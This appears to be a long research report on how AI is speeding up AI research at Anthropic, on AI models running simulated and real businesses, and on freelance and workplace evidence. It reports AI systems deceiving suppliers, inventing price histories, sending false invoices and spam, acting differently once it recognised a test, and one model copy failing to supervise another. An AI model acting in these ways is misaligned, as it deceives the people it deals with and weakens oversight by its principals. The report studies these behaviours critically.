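*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, although companies have long made better models by using more computing power to train them.

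### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

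METR wrote that readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public index supports some acceleration, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 can't establish a doubling by itself. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging the 80% figure. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's judgement is worth taking seriously because it kept control of its methods and conclusions, and because the result surprised its staff. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

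METR (2026) also publicly criticised Anthropic in May, calling the evidence on automated research in the company's February risk report inadequate, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had not yet sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

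The arrangement still has weaknesses. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published far more about how its agents perform on internal work, and that Google is starting to do the same. Google's data imply that its model could do internal tasks of only about nine minutes with 80% reliability. This is consistent with a doubling at Anthropic, since a researcher who hands over hundreds of short tasks and checks each one can still work much faster.

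### Twelve times faster, according to staff

Anthropic's employees report much bigger speed-ups for themselves than METR found for the company. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they rated themselves on average about 12 times faster in October with the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Earlier figures were lower. In the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic reported a median productivity multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. The thread's author suspected that even these were inflated. In response to a later figure of 4, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR similarly criticized the February risk report's survey for using a small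 sample and coarse answer options and for counting one missing answer as a no.

The rise from 2 to 12 probably reflects some real change, since exaggeration alone seems unlikely to have grown sixfold in a year. But Anthropic asked different people different questions each time, and METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can believe AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

A person can also be right about speed and still overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable). Suppose a researcher builds a dashboard in one hour instead of twelve. The work went 12 times faster, but if nobody would have spent twelve hours on that dashboard, it was probably worth much less than twelve hours of work.

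Records of merged code don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Merging means accepting a change into the shared code, so it is a stricter measure than passing tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of a set of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half the AI-written changes that passed the tests on a common benchmark.

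Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and each project still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding would let the researcher finish only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced far more than that, so they must have found uses for the extra code.

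The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader described a less impressive gain, in which a team tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

### From faster coding to better models

A simple calculation shows how a company can write code eight times as fast and improve its models much more slowly than that. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of it coding. The other half goes on choosing a direction, designing experiments and interpreting the results, which AI does not speed up. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes:

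50 / 8 + 50 ≈ 56 hours

The researcher is now about 1.8 times as productive. But research needs computing power as well as labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in software, meaning better algorithms and training methods, depends on both:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labour rises to 1.8 times its previous trend and computing power for research stays on its previous trend, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4.

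Models improve through both better software and more computing power for the final training run. If each used to contribute half of the improvement, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace is the average of 1.4 for software and 1 for compute, or 1.2 times the old pace. On these assumptions, coding eight times as fast has made models improve only about 20% faster.

The table adds two more cases. In the second, researchers switch to projects that need more code and produce eight times as much of it, as Anthropic's researchers did. This case assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, which makes labour 8^0.5 times as productive. In the third, staff are 12 times faster at everything, as they reported on Slack.

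| | Coding 8 times faster, same projects | Coding 8 times faster, more code-heavy projects | Everything 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.8 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Software progress | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Overall improvement of models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

A 12-fold gain in individual researchers' work and a roughly 2-fold gain for the company are therefore less contradictory than they look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation in reverse. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from a doubling of overall progress and estimates that this requires software progress to be about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.

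Cotra raises this to roughly 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each new discovery then takes more work. She notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. The agreement supports her estimate only weakly, because both numbers are very uncertain.

Under the assumptions in the first column, even instant coding would raise the overall pace to only about 1.23 times its original level, so faster coding alone could not double it. If METR is right about both the doubling and its main cause, AI must already be helping with much of the rest of the work, such as planning experiments and analysing results.

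### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli offers another explanation. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but Tadepalli's argument concerns computing power for research. In the formula above, labour alone would have to rise about sevenfold to triple software progress. If computing power for research also triples, labour only has to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

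This is a good objection to the 80%, but it depends partly on how one divides the credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI indirectly caused that part too. The distinction matters more for forecasts, since a company can run more copies of a model only if it has the chips, which take time to manufacture. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which might have shown how much went into capabilities research.

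The answer also bears on the theory of weak links, under which even unlimited research effort could only double software progress at an elasticity of 0.5. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must more than double for overall progress to double. So either research effort can replace computing power more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic had considerably more computing power for experiments, and the public evidence does not show which.

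### No clear bottleneck for the coming year

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Chan and Huamani give limits on computing power and data as examples of the bottlenecks METR looked for. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot tell how large a shortage METR could have detected.

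The finding fits the calculation above. Limited computing power already offsets a good part of what AI adds to labour, which is why a twelvefold gain in labour speeds up progress only two- or threefold. METR claims that further gains in labour would still bring further progress, which could be true even if each gain brought less than the one before.

But a company needs ever greater uplift to keep up a faster pace. New discoveries keep getting harder. Companies used to compensate by hiring, but Cotra points out that they cannot suddenly hire several times as fast. AI has to make up the difference, so the pace could fall back if models stopped improving at research, even without any new shortage. If they keep improving, each generation could help build the next one sooner.

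People still direct the most important work. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration up to October therefore came mainly from people working with AI. A model that could run whole research programmes would add to that acceleration.

### What AI researchers expected in 2024

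Two years earlier, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about which parts of their work AI might take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as writing code and fixing errors. They did not expect AI to take over forming hypotheses or interpreting results, which they thought required deeper reasoning and more reliability.

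The researchers disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years AI agents would carry out experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between.

The order they predicted has been fairly accurate. Coding sped up first, and people at Anthropic still lead the most important parts of training. The low estimates of the pace have proved too low. In METR's pilot, replacing one 2026 model with another made people 80% faster, which is more than the supposed upper bound for all AI assistance. The participants were making a program more efficient, a task that Owen's interviewees had been unsure AI could do.

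The interviews also show why hours are a poor measure of what AI contributes. The researchers spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project. If AI did everything else, it might save most of their hours but still leave them with the decisions that determine whether a project is any good. One interviewee warned that hours could greatly understate or overstate the effect of automation.

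Some researchers doubted that they could hand over the coding to AI at all, because they needed to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. When an experiment took two days to set up, the researcher may have learned something from doing the work. Measuring the volume of code or the time saved would not show whether that learning had been lost.

### Is AI research a guide to laboratory science?

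AI research and laboratory science both depend on experiments, so a researcher who thinks faster may just wait longer for results. The large difference between the speed-up Anthropic's staff feel in their own work and the speed-up METR measured for the company as a whole is therefore likely to appear in laboratories too.

The size of the speed-up is much less likely to carry over. Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks, with 20 weeks of reading, analysis and writing and 80 weeks of growing cells, preparing samples and waiting. If AI made the first part 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the project would take about 82 weeks, which is only about 1.2 times as fast.

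An AI company can run more experiments at the same time by using more chips, and a program can set them up. A laboratory needs more equipment and trained people to do the same, and no amount of money can shorten some of the waiting. A study of whether a drug helps mice live longer takes about as long as the mice live. AI researchers also get a score soon after an experiment ends, whereas a biologist may need to repeat a measurement several times to rule out a fluke.

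The 1.2 figure would be too low if AI also let laboratories skip experiments, for instance by reliably picking the 10 most promising compounds from 100. METR's results from Anthropic are weak evidence on whether models can do this, because they concern well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Experiments like METR's pilot could test this directly by randomly assigning scientists to different models and comparing what they find in the laboratory.

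## Experiments with AI in business decisions

It takes much longer to learn whether a business decision was right than whether an AI experiment worked, but several groups have put AI models in charge of simulated and real businesses.

Managers do at least three kinds of work. They predict, for example, how many drinks a shop will sell at $3 each. They choose between conflicting aims, such as pleasing a customer and making a profit, which even a perfect forecast doesn't settle. They also answer for the result, and can be fired or sued for a bad decision. Simulations mainly test prediction and some choices between growth and safety. AI-run shops test prediction and choice with real customers. None of these experiments has tested responsibility, because the people who set up the business always bore the losses.

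### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, created the best-known simulation, Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries never arrive and some customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end.

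In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average. An ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less than that, so the gap doesn't show that models are worse at this task than most people.

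Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index, came only 12th in the vending-machine test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But they make the score hard to interpret, because a model may treat real suppliers quite differently from those it takes to be fictional.

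The bank balance also leaves out things a real owner would care about. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real company that did this could lose its suppliers or end up in court.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026), a larger test from the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, gave 18 models ¥100,000 each (about $15,000) to run up to four online stores for a simulated year. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers are based on data from Alibaba's marketplaces. Of the suppliers, 152 are fraudulent and overcharge, deliver too few goods or deliver defective ones.

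A hidden formula determines what customers buy, so the model has to infer demand from its sales. Almost every action uses part of a ten-hour working day. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes and messaging suppliers takes 30, so the model must also decide what is worth finding out. Each model played the year five times. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Average final assets, as a multiple of the starting money | Share of purchasing money paid to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs out of 5 |
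|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 18.5% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 3.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 4.2 | 6.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 | 12.6% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.01 | 20.1% | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and avoiding fraud, but GPT-5.6 Sol made far more money. Models could often absorb losses from fraud, because an overpriced item could still be resold at a profit and a short delivery still included 60% to 70% of the goods.

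GPT-5.5 has the third-highest average even though it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. An investor in a hundred such stores might accept that risk, but a family with one store probably wouldn't. The simulation can measure profit and risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk is worth taking.

In June 2026, researchers at Princeton released CEO-Bench, which comes closer to corporate strategy. According to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a model runs a start-up for 500 simulated days with $1 million in cash. It sets prices and budgets, chooses research projects and sells to 26 groups of customers whose preferences it cannot see. Most models went bankrupt. Claude Fable 5 survived both of its runs and ended the better one with $47 million, for a computing cost of $386. A real start-up is very unlikely to multiply its cash 47 times in 16 months, so the result mainly shows that Fable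 5 could work out the rules of the simulated market.

### How simulated businesses fail

Some runs in *E-Commerce Bench* ended in bankruptcy. Stores pay for stock straight away, but the marketplace holds their revenue for nine days after a sale. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. In one Qwen3.5-Plus run, the model filled four stores with stock in January, could not sell it and went bankrupt in May.

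Nearly every model also failed to get better prices with experience. A buyer who once got an item for ¥40 should aim for ¥40 or less next time. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier and calculated how much more each cost than the best price the model had already obtained. They then divided the average excess by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. The median ratio was 1.37, and a ratio above 1 means that prices got worse over time. Only two of the 18 models scored below 1, which means their prices improved.

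Models did not learn to avoid fraud either. For 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for items that the model bought from the same supplier at least twice.

Forgetting is one likely cause. The software deletes the oldest messages whenever the record gets too long. A model can save up to 20 notes, but only 2% of the models' actions involved them. Fan and colleagues could not tell whether the models had lost the information or had failed to use it.

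Models also rarely revisited important decisions such as pricing. About 72% of their actions were the routine tasks of shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing money and listing stock. Fewer than 1% of their actions changed a price, and half the models averaged under three price changes a year, even as seasons and promotions shifted demand. These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

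### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, mostly through poor choices. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

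Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, its main weakness was in choosing between conflicting aims. Claudius could identify the discounts as costly, but it still tended to accommodate whoever was asking.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for tracking customers and costs. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic compared this to bureaucracy, which provides institutional memory.

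Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A company that used one copy of a model to supervise another could have the same problem.

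Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for purchases without checking with a human. People also corrected several of its mistakes. Claudius and Cash were about to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in operation with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The sales figure doesn't show whether the machines made a profit. Customers could still ruin a shop if they tried. Futurism recounts that Wall Street Journal journalists got a similar system to buy a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and that the business collapsed.

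### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent based on Claude. Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human assistants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

Luna, the AI running a San Francisco store, started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The reporter found an odd mix of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and no other customers. The reporter also wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions.

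It is unclear how much Luna managed. One assistant told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as holding a checklist. Staff sometimes ignored its instructions, for instance when it asked them to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asked someone to remove it. The assistant still called it a decent manager, mainly because it was flexible about time off.

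*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it before the dismissal. The decision may have been reasonable, but a manager who forgets the rules can easily apply them to one employee and not another.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. Within about a month it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that spending covered one-off set-up costs.

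Mona was worse at ordering supplies than at paperwork. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

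By November the café still made no profit. Most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). The novelty may have attracted some of the early customers.

These are only two businesses, and many new shops lose money at first. Andon Labs did not open a matching shop with a human manager, so nobody knows how much of the loss the AI caused. The stock mistakes are easier to judge, because any competent manager would know not to order eggs for a café without a stove.

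### Businesses that AI models founded

Andon Labs had already decided to open a shop and a café before Luna and Mona took over. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, the models also had to come up with the business. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five real online companies, and each company had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The models could advertise but not send unsolicited messages, and they got no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules and reports that all 15 companies lost money.

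GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. A company called Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503. Over 77 hours, the easiest way to get a good score was to do very little. A company that finds its first customers may be worth more than one that has saved its cash, but the period was too short to tell.

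Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier test with even worse results. Seven models each received $300 and a computer, and were told only to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, and most chose to stay idle for much of that time. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 sent spam to job seekers. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but a company with real owners would also have had to deal with the people who received them.

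Models that multiply their money in simulations lose it in real businesses, probably in part because simulations supply the customers. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the model chooses from products that people already want, and the main problems are stock, prices and suppliers. Luna had to find something that passers-by would buy, and the models in *Make Me a Million-Bench* had to invent something people would buy. Simulations also last a year or more, so a business has time to recover from a slow start.

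### Experiments on strategy and advice

In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues (2024) had 344 people, mostly students with some bank executives, run a much larger company, a carmaker in a simulated American market. GPT-4o then played the same game. It beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profit, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner. It handled sudden shocks badly, such as the fall in demand during the pandemic, because it had committed too heavily to growth. GPT-4o is now obsolete, but two years later GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern of high average profits and frequent bankruptcy.

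Other experiments use AI as an adviser. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition. They found that language models could write and assess business plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Like SWE-Lancer's management tasks, the comparison relies on people's opinions, which is a weakness because investors often back companies that fail.

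*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a field experiment on how AI advice affected small businesses in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 640 business owners to receive either an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%.

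The owners still had to decide which advice to follow. A struggling owner may have less money to try things out and less experience to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Today's much better models might give fewer bad suggestions, but an owner would still need the time and money to act on good ones, which was also the difficulty in the Indian textile mills.

A good adviser also notices when the client has asked for the wrong thing. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 95 tasks built from real projects in which an engineer improves a customer's systems. In one, a vice president at a drilling company wants a chat box and a daily summary email to show the board. But the company is losing money because a script blames a contractor for the wrong delays, which holds up compensation owed to the company. The vice president has said this script is outside the project.

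The score measures how much the model improves the customer's business results. Leaving everything unchanged scores 0, an expert's solution scores 1, and doing exactly what the customer asked scores at most 0.2. The model also loses points for taking up employees' time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 0.56, and fully solved 14 of the 95 tasks.

To find out where the models struggled, Yang and colleagues gave them different amounts of information about the same 20 projects. The three best models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when they were given the real problem and all the relevant rules. They scored between 0.39 and 0.62 when they had to discover the rules by asking people and reading documents. Replacing the clear statement of the problem with the customer's misleading request lowered scores by at most another 0.08. So the best models were fairly good at identifying the real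 problem despite a misleading request, but worse at finding rules they hadn't been given.

### Why business decisions are hard to grade

Major decisions are so rare that it can take decades to measure how well someone makes them. Suppose a manager is right 60% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. An evaluator would need about 194 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At four major decisions a year, that would take almost 50 years. Fan and colleagues could study thousands of purchases because each was small and the simulated year took little real time.

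The example also assumes that someone can tell which decisions were right. Events such as a recession or a competitor's bankruptcy can make a good decision fail or a bad one succeed. If a company buys a rival, its owners see what happened afterwards but not what would have happened without the purchase.

Past decisions are an obvious source of test cases because their outcomes are known. But a model's training data may include those outcomes, so the model could give the right answer about whether a famous merger was wise without any skill at judging mergers. Evaluators could use decisions made after the model's training ended, but then they have to wait for the results.

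A simulation avoids some of these problems because researchers can replay the same year with one decision changed. They can then see what the alternative would have led to, but only under the simulation's rules. Randomised experiments like the one in Kenya measure real outcomes, and including many businesses reduces the effect of noise. Such experiments can test advice to small firms, but researchers cannot randomly assign hundreds of large companies to an AI chief executive.

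An AI's predictions are easier to check than its choices. Before opening each branch, a company could record sales forecasts from the AI and from its managers, then compare both with actual sales a year later. After hundreds of forecasts, it would learn who predicts sales more accurately, but not whether opening branches was a better use of the money than developing a new product.

### Who answers for the decision

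Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every corporate director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law. An AI system therefore cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. The same law makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing its management.

But directors can delegate a great deal. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. It describes those experts as persons, so it is less clear how far it protects directors who rely on an AI system's own recommendation.

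Real control could pass to AI without any change in the law. A board might begin by asking a model to summarise its options, and later have it choose which options to include and recommend one. If its recommendations did well for a few years, directors would have to justify rejecting one but not accepting one. The directors would still vote, but they might no longer know enough to propose an alternative.

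To check whether this had happened, a company could occasionally insert a seriously flawed proposal and see whether the directors noticed. The company would learn more from this than from a low rejection rate, which could just mean that the recommendations were good. Seymour Cash would probably have failed such a test, because it readily approved the onion contract.

Luna, the AI at Andon Market, told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop and was in effect its chief executive. Fortune (2026) describes the business as having no human "decision-makers", but people keep the legal responsibility, since Andon Labs legally employs the staff and its founders signed the lease. Luna also said that the shop's success or failure was "on me", though it has no savings to lose and nobody can sue it.

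Owners can replace a model that performs badly, but this protects them less than being able to fire a human manager, who may be more careful because they risk dismissal. Directors still bear the legal risk. If a merger recommended by an AI failed, shareholders could sue the directors who approved it, even if none of them could explain the model's recommendation.

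## Evidence from use at work, hiring and productivity

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval. Records of freelance work, hiring and productivity from around that time show changes mostly in cheap projects and jobs for young workers. These changes are much smaller than the drastic decline in the market for office work that we would expect if high task scores turned directly into economic change.

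### Freelance work

Automation should affect freelance marketplaces early, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting projects. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of postings and contracts on Upwork. OpenAI reports that demand is shifting between services, that a wider range of projects now call for AI, and that clients bundle tasks differently than before.

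Vollna, a data company, examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 large categories. Postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In early 2026, Upwork's managers said that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

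AI probably did not cause the whole drop in postings. Language models are very good at translation, yet translation postings fell less than those for IT and networking. A weak economy or clients leaving for other sites would also reduce postings.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, instead studied 2.26 million contracts completed by 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful. Clients may have decided that a cheaper freelancer with AI was good enough.

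虎嗅网 reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, though average revenue per contract fell by 13%. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports a 154% rise in demand for AI annotation and data labelling. This work is similar to what people once did on Mechanical Turk, so AI has created demand for some of the routine work that it can also do.

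Projects involving AI also have larger budgets, mainly because they involve more work. After adjusting for the type of work and the month of posting, OpenAI and Upwork found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). On hourly contracts, the rates that clients posted were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, those two differences would raise the cost of a project by about 43%:

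1.015 × 1.41 ≈ 1.43

This explains most of a 52% difference, although the budgets and the hours come from different sets of contracts. The figures are also only associations, since clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

Part of the extra work is probably integration. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of another marketplace, Freelancer.com, found that 49% of job posts related to GPT models asked for someone to build ChatGPT into software. A client can get a product description directly from ChatGPT, but needs a programmer to connect a chatbot to a booking system, test it and fix what breaks.

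A drop of 7% is far smaller than the near-total automation that GDPval scores might suggest. It is much closer to the 4.2% of whole projects that the best model completed on the Remote Labor Index in early 2026. The match is partly coincidence, because the index leaves out most writing. Still, it suggests that performance on whole projects predicts what clients will stop buying better than performance on single assignments with all the files attached. The contract data end in spring 2026, before the best score on the index rose to 41.3%, so contracts from 2027 will be a much harder test of whether freelancers can keep their work.

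### What people hand over and what they share

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies how people use Claude. For the latest report, from June 2026, Anthropic rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how many of the decisions people left to the model. People left the fewest decisions to Claude when they asked for calculations, translations and answers to simple questions, and the most when they asked for apps, websites, games and presentations.

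Translation is the more routine task, and someone who asks for one hands over all the work but hardly any decisions, because the original text largely determines the answer. A person who asks for a website also lets Claude choose the layout, wording and code. By this measure, people already delegate a good deal of judgement, although mostly on things they can inspect afterwards.

How much people delegate also depends on the product. A typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Code sessions use stronger models more often, but most of the difference in delegation remains when both groups use Sonnet, a mid-range model. Many people could therefore delegate more than they do now without a better model.

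In November 2025, people shared the work with Claude in 52% of conversations on its website and handed it over in 45%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. People stay especially involved in well-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text as those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

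Anthropic's survey covers about 9,700 regular Claude users, who are not typical of workers in general. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other things, such as drafting documents. Many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. The more experienced group may know more about what their jobs require, or they may overrate their own skills.

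Research appears more often, but unevenly across tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study in which Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, although researchers spend only about 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

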